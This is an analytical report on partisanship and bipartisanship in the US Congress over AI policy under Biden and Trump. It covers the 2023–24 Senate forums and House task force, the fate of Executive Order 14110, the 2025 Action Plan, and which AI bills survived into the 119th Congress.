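# Partisanship and Bipartisanship in Congress on AI Policy under Biden and Trump

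## What did the two bipartisan inquiries of 2023 and 2024 agree on?

Artificial intelligence became a major subject in Congress in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Members introduced bills on deceptive election ads, research funding, jobs and the licensing of powerful AI systems. Each chamber also set up a bipartisan group to work out what the two parties could support together. The Senate's group published its recommendations in May 2024, and the House's group followed in December. A month later Donald Trump, a Republican, succeeded Joe Biden, a Democrat, as president and on his first day revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's main directive on AI. The two documents therefore provide a baseline for judging later cooperation.

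In Congress, "bipartisan" can describe a bill with one sponsor from each party or a bill that nearly every member supports.

### Party control and the path of a bill

In the 118th Congress, from January 2023 to January 2025, Democrats controlled the Senate with 51 of its 100 seats, counting independents who caucused with them. Republicans held a narrow majority in the House, and Biden was president. When the 119th Congress began in January 2025, Republicans had majorities in both chambers, with 53 seats in the Senate, and Trump took office on 20 January.

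A bill normally goes first to the committee that handles its subject. The committee may hold hearings and then a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never get that far. Those that do still need floor time, and the majority party controls the schedule. In the House, the majority's leaders choose which bills come up, and a committee they dominate usually sets the terms of debate. In the Senate, the presiding officer by custom recognises the majority leader first, which in practice lets the leader decide what the chamber takes up next. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, and a bill that has not become law when the Congress ends must start again.

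The House and Senate both require only a simple majority to pass most bills, but Senate rules set no general time limit on debate, and ending debate takes 60 votes, except on certain budget bills. The Senate can skip this step by unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. An ambitious AI law therefore needed support from both parties, including at least nine Republican senators in 2023 or at least seven Democratic senators in 2025. Under these rules, a bill with wide support in both parties can also fail because the Senate has no floor time for it, so the lack of a vote is poor evidence of partisan opposition.

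### Nine closed sessions in the Senate

Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader in the 118th Congress, thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI. Axios' *Schumer, humbled by AI, crafts crash course for Senate* (2023) reports that he wanted colleagues to learn the subject before trying to regulate it, and that he accepted that a bipartisan consensus was still a long way off. He recruited another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group and hosted nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" between 13 September and 6 December 2023. The group counted more than 150 expert participants; Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests.

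The first forum drew the most attention, with attendees including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and union and civil rights leaders. Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and by his account in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, everyone in the room raised a hand. The question was broad enough that someone who wanted a new federal regulator and someone who wanted a few voluntary standards could both say yes. Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023) quotes him conceding that no consensus had emerged on licensing, testing or other methods.

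The clearest disagreement was over licensing, and it did not follow party lines. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted a federal body that could audit certain AI systems for harms before granting their developers a licence. Microsoft backed this approach. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reports, citing a person who was there, that IBM's chief executive spoke against it at the meeting. The article also describes a broader split in Congress, often along party lines, between members more worried about overregulation and members more worried about the risks. Young, stating the cautious Republican position, told the reporters he had joined to make sure that Congress acted, but not "more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require."

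At the second forum, on innovation, all the participants agreed that Washington should fund AI research at least at the levels recommended by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier federal advisory body. Those levels were $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion a year from 2026. Many of the participants led companies or worked at universities that stood to gain from such spending, so their agreement is weak evidence of how elected representatives would weigh it against other uses of the money.

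Other sessions produced sharper disputes. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, followed the series for Tech Policy Press and interviewed participants. At the seventh forum, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA asked for a federal right over a person's voice and likeness, while the Motion Picture Association wanted stronger free-speech protections before it would support the draft bill. At the eighth, on catastrophic risk, Schumer asked 17 guests to give their probability of doom in thirty seconds or less. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that those who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the answer. The ninth, on national security, had 21 guests, of whom two came from civil liberties groups and one from a union.

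Young nonetheless said before the seventh forum that he was surprised by how little the guests had disagreed about the role of government, though he thought labor might still divide people.

Senators from both parties objected to the format. Hawley said he would not attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech", as Jalonick and O'Brien reported. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to technology billionaires lobbying Congress in private, although she attended the first session. John Thune of South Dakota, then the Republicans' second-ranking senator and from January 2025 the majority leader, complained that senators could not ask questions aloud and said he hoped Congress would return to its regular committee process. Warren's and Thune's criticisms appear in NBC News Clone's *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*, a reformatted copy of an NBC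 News story. VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings* noted that an advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had criticised closed-door briefings as early as June. Miller estimated that well-known figures from technology companies made up around 60 percent of the guests at the first forum.

Rounds, one of the organisers, replied that cameras encourage grandstanding and that senators would be more willing to ask basic questions without them. Schumer promised that any bill would still go through committee. His office also published participants' prepared remarks, including those in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. One academic critic of the first guest list told Miller that later ones were more varied. Outsiders could read what each guest had come to argue, but not how anyone responded to a challenge, which the hosts thought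 was the most valuable part.

Low attendance at the later forums is another reason to be careful about calling the outcome a Senate consensus. More than 65 senators came to the first forum, but by December the participants were mainly the four host senators and their guests. Miller lists only two other senators at the eighth forum, both Democrats, and five at the ninth.

### The roadmap of May 2024

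In October 2023 Schumer was still promising "comprehensive, bipartisan AI legislation" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate's Second AI Insight Forum*). By December the aim had narrowed. Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in and told reporters that the group had "five or six" bills in view, without naming them (Axios, *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023). On 15 May 2024 the four released a 31-page policy roadmap (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, 2024), which contained no bill text.

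The working group's firmest recommendation was that Congress reach the commission's figure of at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation "as soon as possible", and use emergency appropriations to close the gap in the meantime. The money would fund work that included the national laboratories, chip research, and AI testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. It would also fund the AI Safety Institute that Biden's administration had set up at NIST. Defense spending would be additional. The four senators did not say which taxes or spending cuts would pay for it, and their recommendation did not bind the committees that write spending bills.

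The roadmap also endorsed specific bills, or parts of them:

- the CREATE AI Act, which would put the National AI Research Resource (a program giving researchers computing power, data and tools) on a permanent legal footing;
- prize-style research competitions, on the model of a section of the Future of AI Innovation Act and of the AI Grand Challenges Act;
- the Small Business Technological Advancement Act, to let small firms use federally backed loans for software and cloud services;
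- a bill to have the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure how automation affects jobs;
- one section of the four hosts' own Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, ordering a study of gaps in financial regulation.

Not one of these provisions would place a new duty on a company that builds AI.

The working group asked committees to "consider", "explore" or "investigate" regulation. It encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and to hold back any that could not meet industry standards, but it did not propose a legal requirement to test models before release. Instead, it recommended that committees develop a framework for deciding when such a requirement would be warranted. On liability, it asked committees to consider whether developers, deployers and users needed clearer standards. On discrimination, it held that existing civil rights and consumer laws must apply to AI, acknowledged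 that "some have concerns" about disparate impact (harm that falls more heavily on one group, even without intent), and left any new rules for high-risk uses to be drafted case by case. It did not mention licensing, which had sponsors in both parties.

The four senators were firmer in supporting a strong national data privacy law and legislation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. But they did not say whether a federal privacy law should override stronger state laws or whether individuals should be able to sue, the two questions that had held up earlier bills.

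People who had hoped for rules reacted harshly. In Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, Alondra Nelson, who had led the writing of Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and had spoken at the second forum, called the roadmap "stripped of our shared values of public benefit, corporate accountability" and protection of basic rights. *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, was more neutral but similarly found that the roadmap had few explicit guardrails and ranked innovation high.

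The roadmap can be read more favourably as a work plan. Richards (2024), a policy director at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, described its 80-odd recommendations as guidance for committees on what to pursue next. The senators wrote that AI fell under too many committees for any one to handle alone, and that they meant to complement the committees' work. Timing was another reason to aim lower, since an election was six months away and the consultancy ML Strategies thought a comprehensive AI law unlikely in that Congress whatever the roadmap contained. This is a fair defence of the decision not to write one large bill, but it does less to explain why the senators offered so little guidance on what smaller bills should require.

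### The House task force

The House inquiry was more formal. In February 2024 the leaders of both parties appointed a task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. Its report came out on 17 December 2024, after the election. Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) noted that Republicans were then weeks from controlling both chambers and the White House.

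Published counts of the House task force report's contents differ. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) quotes the task force's own tally of 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. The law firm Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* gives 85 recommendations. Iyer and Hendrix put the length at 253 pages, while *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) puts it at 273.

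The members set out seven principles. Lawmakers should first ask whether a problem is new or an old one that AI has changed, since existing law may already cover it. They should promote innovation, protect against risks and harms, and equip government to use AI well. They should also regulate by sector, proceed in increments, and keep humans at the center of policy. Regulation by sector has the largest practical consequences. The Food and Drug Administration would deal with AI in medical devices and bank regulators with AI in lending, each using its existing powers and expertise, with no single AI regulator above them. In *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), a spokesman for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said that the findings closely matched the Chamber's own call for a sector-specific, risk-based approach. A drawback is that a general-purpose model, which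 the same company may sell to hospitals, banks and schools, has no obvious regulator.

The task force and the Senate group both wanted sustained federal support for basic AI research and a continuing government role in technical standards and evaluation.

The House members were more definite about the civil rights problem than about its remedy. They found that improper use of AI could break the law and deprive people of their rights. They wanted humans involved in highly consequential decisions, agencies to guard against discriminatory uses, and sector regulators to have the staff and tools to enforce the law. They also favoured exploring whether people affected by an AI-assisted decision should be told about it. Most of these proposals involve agencies applying existing law competently, so a Republican wary of new mandates and a Democrat worried about biased lending software could both support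 them.

The task force's report gave a chapter to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, which the Senate working group had not mentioned. The question was pressing by late 2024 because states had begun to pass their own AI laws, including a broad Colorado law on high-risk AI that May. The task force described preemption as a tool Congress could use for various ends, but one that raised complicated legal and policy problems. It explained that a federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not, and that it can displace state rules on one subject while leaving others alone. The members recommended studying the AI regulations that already applied across sectors. They did not decide whether Congress should preempt state AI laws at all, which ones it should preempt, or whether a federal standard had to be in place first, all questions on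 which members would have to vote in 2025.

### Agreement and deferral

The two groups agreed on some substantive points. Members of both parties endorsed public money for research, federal work on standards and testing, and the application of existing law to AI. None of this agreement was certain in 2023, and the named bills made it somewhat more specific.

It is harder to say why the two inquiries left so much else open. Neither group could pass a law, and committees guard their jurisdiction, but the four senators still gave the appropriators a figure of $32 billion. They could have been as specific about when the law should require tests before release. They may not have done so partly because an expert commission had already supplied the spending figure, while no comparable body had settled when a model is dangerous enough to need a test. The forum on catastrophic risk is some evidence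 for this, since its participants could not agree on how large the danger was.

Uncertainty about the technology explains less in the case of preemption. How much authority to leave to the states is an old political question, which a study of existing rules can inform but not settle. Members who wanted to override state AI laws and members who wanted to protect them could both accept the task force's recommendation because it didn't commit either side to anything.

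## How did each party respond to the end of Biden's order and to Trump's Action Plan?

On 30 October 2023, while the Senate forums were still under way, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of very powerful AI models to report on them to the federal government. Neither inquiry would later propose any new duty on companies that build AI. Congress had passed no law requiring such reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industries important to national defense. Congressional Republicans spent much of the next year arguing that the Act could not support such a rule.

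### What the order required

Most of the order instructed federal agencies on matters from hiring AI specialists to preventing discrimination by algorithms. Section 4.2 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) contained the duty on private developers. The duty applied to any "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) that could do well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

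Companies developing or planning to develop such a model had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity. The order did not require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model.

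### The argument in 2023 and 2024

Democrats welcomed the order the same day. Schumer called it "a massive step forward" in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement on President Biden's Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*. In *Cantwell Applauds President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023), Maria Cantwell of Washington, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, praised the new safety institute and its standards for outside testing. In *Jayapal, Markey Statement on President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2023), released by Jayapal's office, Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington and Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts thanked Biden for including the principles of his Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, as they had urged.

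The White House (2023) quoted praise for the order from six members of Congress, all Democrats. The administration chose whom to quote, so the list is poor evidence of what Republicans thought. Several of the Democrats also said that an executive order was not enough. Blumenthal, who said the order mirrored the framework he had written with Hawley, wanted Congress to put its standards into law. Mark Warner of Virginia, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was impressed by the order's breadth but said many of its sections only scratched the surface (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Senate Intel Chairman Warner on President Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

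The first critics to get much attention came from outside Congress. The Washington Times (2023) quoted NetChoice, a technology trade group, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute in its first-day report on the order, but no Republican member. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, had complained at a hearing earlier that month that the White House was issuing documents "somewhat haphazardly". In his *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* (2023), he said the White House should have built on NIST's risk management framework, a voluntary guide to handling AI's risks. The order did draw on that framework, and Lieu specifically praised this part of it.

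Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told a November hearing that Biden's order put "unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burdens" on developers, according to FedScoop's *House Energy & Commerce chair critiques Biden’s AI executive order*. She agreed with Biden, however, that the country needed a privacy law. Doris Matsui of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, defended the order at the same hearing as a consequential step toward responsible governance of AI.

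In December McMorris Rodgers challenged the order's legal basis, saying that using the Defense Production Act this way "moves us into a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser, replied that the department was only gathering information. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports both remarks. Khan's description fits the text better, since the order gave officials no power to refuse approval. Her worry is easier to defend as a prediction of what might follow once companies had to hand over their test results.

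Rounds, who was already working on AI legislation with Democrats, told reporters that month that he did not doubt Biden's intentions, "but we'd like to do this with legislation." He was blunter in January 2024, telling Politico that "there's not a national emergency" on AI (excerpted in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order*, 2024).

Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, held two House subcommittee hearings on the order, and her position hardened between them. The House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Hearing on White House Policy on AI* (2023) shows that at the first she stressed the government's need to recruit AI experts. At the second, on 21 March 2024, she called the use of the Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal", according to the committee's transcript, *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). She also said that reporting might drive developers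 abroad and that the collected data would attract foreign hackers. She overstated the reporting duty when she said developers had to notify the government if they were "even considering" new AI systems, since it covered only very large models. Her prepared text, in the committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024), had included the word "powerful".

Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, answered by quoting witnesses Republicans had invited to the first hearing. Those witnesses had called the order an important step and asked Congress to follow it with legislation.

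Mace's legal case drew on a letter from 20 state attorneys general, who argued that the Act lets a president promote production but not regulate a new technology. That argument was stronger than her point that the country was not at war, because the Act's power to collect information from industry does not depend on a war or a declared emergency. Trump revoked the order before any court had decided whether reports on AI safety tests were related closely enough to defense production to fall under that power.

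Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed broad AI regulation regardless of who wrote it. At a markup in July 2024, he criticised the administration's executive actions and many of the AI bills before the committee. He accused large companies of exaggerating AI's dangers so that regulation would shield them from competitors. In the same speech, which the committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he promoted the Take It Down Act, his bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar against fake explicit images of real people.

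Some Republicans, like Hawley with his licensing plan, were willing to go further than Biden had, as long as Congress did it. In April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas joined Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent, in a letter to the Senate working group (Office of Sen. Jack Reed, 2024). They proposed federal oversight of the most powerful models, including a requirement to notify the government before training one.

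### From the platform to the revocation

In the platform it adopted on 15 July 2024, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's order. It called the order "dangerous" and said that it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The platform did not mention the Defense Production Act. Rounds's complaint had been about who should make the rules, and a new statute could have met it. A statute with the same content as the order would not have satisfied the party, because it objected to the content itself.

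Thierer blamed Biden for the change in tone. In a statement reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, he argued that the order "quickly politicized this issue and derailed the bipartisan momentum" for legislation. The timing partly supports him, since Republican criticism grew after October 2023. But Senate Republicans put their names to the roadmap seven months after the order, and House Republicans agreed to the task force report in December 2024, so the order clearly did not end cooperation. The forums had also shown, before Biden acted, how far members were from agreeing on mandatory rules.

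Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. He did so through a single order that cancelled many of Biden's actions, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). Biden had acted when Congress had failed to legislate, according to Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). The federal reporting duty therefore ended with no statute to replace it.

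On 23 January Trump signed a replacement order that required officials to write an AI action plan within 180 days and review agencies' actions under Biden's order. It imposed no reporting duty on developers and called for AI systems free from ideological bias. Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* (2025) described this as scrapping Biden-era protections, including those against biased algorithms.

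It is unclear how individual members of either party reacted that week, and the evidence does not justify listing any of them as silent. Trump signed dozens of orders in those days, and Republicans had announced the repeal six months earlier, so a member who issued no statement on AI may have had more urgent things to respond to.

As incoming chairman of the Commerce Committee, Cruz said he wanted "a very light touch regulatory environment", according to Davis Polk's *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development*. In May 2025 he said that Biden's order "would have crippled AI in America", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. He contrasted the order with the approach to the early internet under Bill Clinton, a Democrat.

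### The Action Plan of July 2025

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan called for faster construction of data centers, lighter regulation and more exports of American AI. It also kept a role for government in evaluating powerful models, especially for risks to national security. The plan proposed that agencies consider a state's AI laws when awarding certain federal funds, so states with rules the administration thought burdensome might get less.

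The same day, Trump signed a companion order barring federal agencies from buying AI models with what it defined as ideological bias. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the definition covered diversity, equity and inclusion, and critical race theory. The administration also planned to remove references to such subjects from NIST's risk management framework, which Lucas had praised in 2023.

Markey attacked both the plan and the order that day. He wrote to the heads of six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and called the administration's position "factually baseless and patently unconstitutional". According to the Office of Sen. Edward Markey's *Markey says Trump’s AI Action Plan and Executive Order are “factually baseless”* (2025), he accused Republicans of a double standard for complaining about biased chatbots while ignoring the political slant of xAI's chatbot,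 Grok. He objected mainly to the rule on bias, and the letters are much weaker evidence of his views on data centers or model testing.

On the Republican side, GovTech described Trump as a "like-minded ally" of Cruz, who was reportedly preparing a bill creating a single federal framework for AI. Cruz also supported the idea behind the funding proposal, saying in July that states regulating AI should lose federal money because their laws would "strangle AI deployment", according to FOX 4's *Some Texas lawmakers stand against Trump executive order targeting state AI laws*.

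His party was not united behind him. GovTech noted that other Republicans were working with Democrats on safeguards, and three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That vote is a reason to expect Republican unease about the funding proposal, but it was on a different text. These statements are too few to show how either party in Congress received the plan as a whole, or which parts Democrats accepted.

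### Did members respond to the content or to the president?

If party loyalty drove the responses, some members should have praised a policy under one president and attacked nearly the same policy under the other. Two policies appear in some form in both Biden's order and Trump's plan, which allows a comparison of the responses to each.

Biden's order told the National Science Foundation to start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), and Trump's plan supported continuing it. Three months before Biden's order, Young and Rounds had sponsored the program's bill, the CREATE AI Act, with the Democrats Heinrich and Cory Booker (Office of Sen. Todd Young, *Young, Heinrich, Booker, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2023). Trump's endorsement was therefore not what first led the two Republicans to support the program.

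Young and Rounds joined Heinrich and Cantwell in 2024 in praising $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, according to the Hamilton County Reporter's *Sen. Young leads effort to establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Rounds thus supported federal work on testing models while opposing the legal basis for making companies report their results. At the hearing where she called the reporting duty illegal, Mace also welcomed the order's sections on the government's AI workforce and its purchases from private companies.

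Republicans also distinguished between Biden's AI orders. On 14 January 2025, in his last week in office, Biden signed one opening federal land to AI data centers. Republicans said it fitted some of their goals, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden’s AI and Energy Order* (2025). Trump at first wanted to keep it, Shivaram reported in *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (2025). In July, however, he replaced it with his own order on data center permits.

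This is decent evidence that some Republicans judged Biden's policies by their content, though it comes mostly from members who were already working on AI with Democrats or who were commenting on something their party wanted anyway. Cruz opposed heavy regulation under both presidents, and Markey supported civil rights protections under both. Their consistency doesn't show whether they acted on principle or party loyalty, because each man's principles matched his party's position.

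The comparison is even harder to make for Democrats. Cantwell's praise for the safety institute in 2023 would be a good starting point, but the comparison also requires a statement about the evaluation work in Trump's plan, either from her or from another Democrat who had praised Biden's order. Markey's letters do not provide one, and there is too little evidence to tell whether Democrats in general judged the plan by its content.

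## Which bills survived the change of administration?

Every AI bill that the 118th Congress left unfinished expired on 3 January 2025, seventeen days before Trump took office. To survive, a bill needed sponsors who would reintroduce it, then a committee chairman and party leaders willing to schedule it. The five bills below, or closely related ones, returned in the 119th Congress with supporters in both parties. One of them, the Take It Down Act, became law in May 2025.

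| Bill | Lead sponsors | 118th Congress | 119th Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act | Heinrich (D) and Young (R); in the House, Obernolte (R) and Beyer (D) | Senate committee approved it, July 2024 | House committee approved it 29–0, 25 June 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (CAISI) | Obernolte (R) | House committee approved a similar bill, September 2024 | House committee approved it 29–0, 25 June 2026 |
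| Take It Down Act | Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) | Senate passed it, December 2024 | Became law, 19 May 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Durbin (D) and Graham (R); in the House, Ocasio-Cortez (D) and Lee (R) | Senate passed it, July 2024 | Senate passed it, 13 January 2026; no House vote as of 2 December |
| NO FAKES Act | Coons (D) and Blackburn (R) | Introduced, July 2024 | Reintroduced, April 2025; Senate committee vote scheduled for 18 June 2026 |

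### A research program outlives the order behind it

The CREATE AI Act, first introduced in July 2023, would write the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) into law. Training and studying advanced models takes more computing power than most universities can buy, and NAIRR would share the cost. According to *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, researchers, teachers and students at universities, nonprofits and federally funded agencies could apply to use NAIRR's computers and curated datasets. They would also get training and access to testbeds, including some developed with NIST, for trying out AI systems.

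The National Science Foundation has run NAIRR as a pilot since January 2024, as Biden's order instructed. The pilot continued after Trump revoked the order. The foundation already had the power to fund research computing, and Congress had asked for a plan for such a resource in a 2020 law. The order's reporting requirement for AI developers had no similar legal basis and ended with the order.

An agency can still easily end a pilot by canceling it or letting the money run out. A statute would make that harder, though Congress would still have to fund the program each year. The sums so far have been small. Heinrich put $30 million for NAIRR into a Senate spending bill for fiscal year 2025. The federal task force that designed the resource had estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

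The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, two months after the Senate roadmap endorsed it, but neither chamber voted on it before the Congress ended. Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the House task force, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced it in the House in March 2025. The four senators who had introduced it in 2023 reintroduced it in the Senate in April 2026.

They gave different reasons for supporting the bill. Young talked about competition with China. Rounds said the bill would help NAIRR meet the objectives of Trump's AI Action Plan, while Heinrich combined his support with a call for safeguards against AI's harms. Booker worried that a few large companies would otherwise shape the future of AI research, and Obernolte, a Republican, made much the same argument in the House. One of NAIRR's stated goals is still to widen access for groups underrepresented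 in science and engineering, which is a little surprising given the administration's campaign against diversity programs. Neither Young nor Rounds treated that goal as a reason to withdraw support.

### Unanimous votes and disputed amendments

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act by 29 votes to 0. It approved nine other AI bills at the same markup. One of them, also approved 29–0, would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. CAISI, a part of NIST that evaluates AI models, began as Biden's AI Safety Institute. It has never had its own statute, so a commerce secretary could close it.

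In September 2024 the same committee approved an earlier bipartisan bill from Obernolte to set up a similar center at NIST under another name, but the bill expired when the 118th Congress ended.

The new bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but a separate appropriations law would have to supply the money. Congress had provided up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. Obernolte called his bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment raising it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the center would need. Brian Babin of Texas, the Republican chairman, also wanted more than $20 million. Both Republicans were seeking a larger budget for a body that Biden's administration had created, two years after their party's platform had denounced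 his AI order.

Democrats helped shape the bills. The House Science Committee's record of the markup lists three Democratic amendments to the CAISI bill that passed by voice vote. They cover standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models reach their outputs, and tracking AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. Democrats also offered five of the eight substitute texts the committee adopted for the various bills.

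Members argued that day over what else to add to the bills. Republicans defeated two Democratic amendments on recorded votes, both to a bill on AI education at the National Science Foundation. One, from Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, would have written into law the foundation's ExpandAI program, which supports AI research at minority-serving institutions. The other, from Andrea Salinas of Oregon, would have allowed up to eight centers of AI excellence at community colleges and technical schools. Democrats still supported the education bill, which then passed 33–0.

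Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned an amendment on how data centers' energy and water use affects nearby communities, but she did not offer it. She told the committee that "the majority threatened to pull the bill if I even offered this amendment". Babin answered that he encouraged robust debate but that members should not assume the committee would consider every idea. He did not deny her account in the exchange that Roll Call reported.

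Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, called the markup a win but complained that Republicans had voted down some Democratic priorities and barred others from consideration (Office of Representative Zoe Lofgren, *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills*, 2026). She said she hoped the House would take up the bills before the Congress ended.

Little of this disagreement shows in the final tallies. Across ten bills there were two dissenting votes, both from Republicans. Mike Kennedy of Utah opposed a bill on AI literacy in schools, and Daniel Webster of Florida opposed one on measuring data centers' energy and water use. A unanimous vote is good evidence that both parties prefer a bill to nothing, but weaker evidence that they agree on how far to go, because the chairman can keep divisive additions from coming to a vote.

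The research and testing bills may also be folded into a more contentious one. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a wider framework that would put both NAIRR and CAISI into law and preempt many state AI laws. If leaders choose that framework, two provisions that nobody on the committee opposed will depend on a vote about preempting the states.

### How the Take It Down Act became law

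Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a child. The act also requires websites and apps that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, and give people a way to submit these requests.

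The Senate passed the Take It Down Act by unanimous consent in December 2024. Congressional leaders then added it to a large year-end spending deal, which would have gotten it through the House. President-elect Trump and Elon Musk attacked the deal for reasons unrelated to deepfakes, and it collapsed. The shorter spending bill that replaced it did not include the act.

Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the Take It Down Act in January 2025, and the Senate passed it again by unanimous consent on 13 February. In March Cruz, now chairman of the Commerce Committee, held a roundtable with Representative Maria Elvira Salazar of Florida, the bill's Republican sponsor in the House. Melania Trump and victims of fake images called for a House vote at the event. House leaders pledged there to move the bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House Leaders Pledge to Advance ‘Take It Down’ Act*.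 The House passed it on 28 April by 409 to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

The law has the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the government's main consumer protection agency, enforce the removal duty. A platform that ignores valid requests commits an unfair or deceptive practice, for which the FTC can seek fines. Congress therefore did not have to create a regulator, which suited Cruz's general opposition to new AI rules. The duty falls on the platforms where images appear and places no new obligation on companies that build image generators.

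Few people objected to the criminal ban, but two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected to the removal duty. They argued that 48 hours was too short to check whether a complaint was genuine, and that platforms would protect themselves by deleting whatever anyone reported, including lawful pornography, journalism and satire. The law has no specific penalty for a false report. Trump gave the critics an example of possible misuse in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law too, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

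The sponsors replied that they had written the bill narrowly. It covers an AI-made image only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture of the individual, and the criminal ban has an exception for matters of public concern. A removal request must include a signature and a good-faith statement that the person shown did not consent. These provisions limit who can go to prison, but they do less to answer the complaint about removal, since a company with two days to decide may find it cheapest to accept every signed statement as true.

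Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for a criminal ban for years, feared that the agency would take enforcement action against platforms the administration disliked, and that platforms friendly to the administration would feel free to ignore victims.

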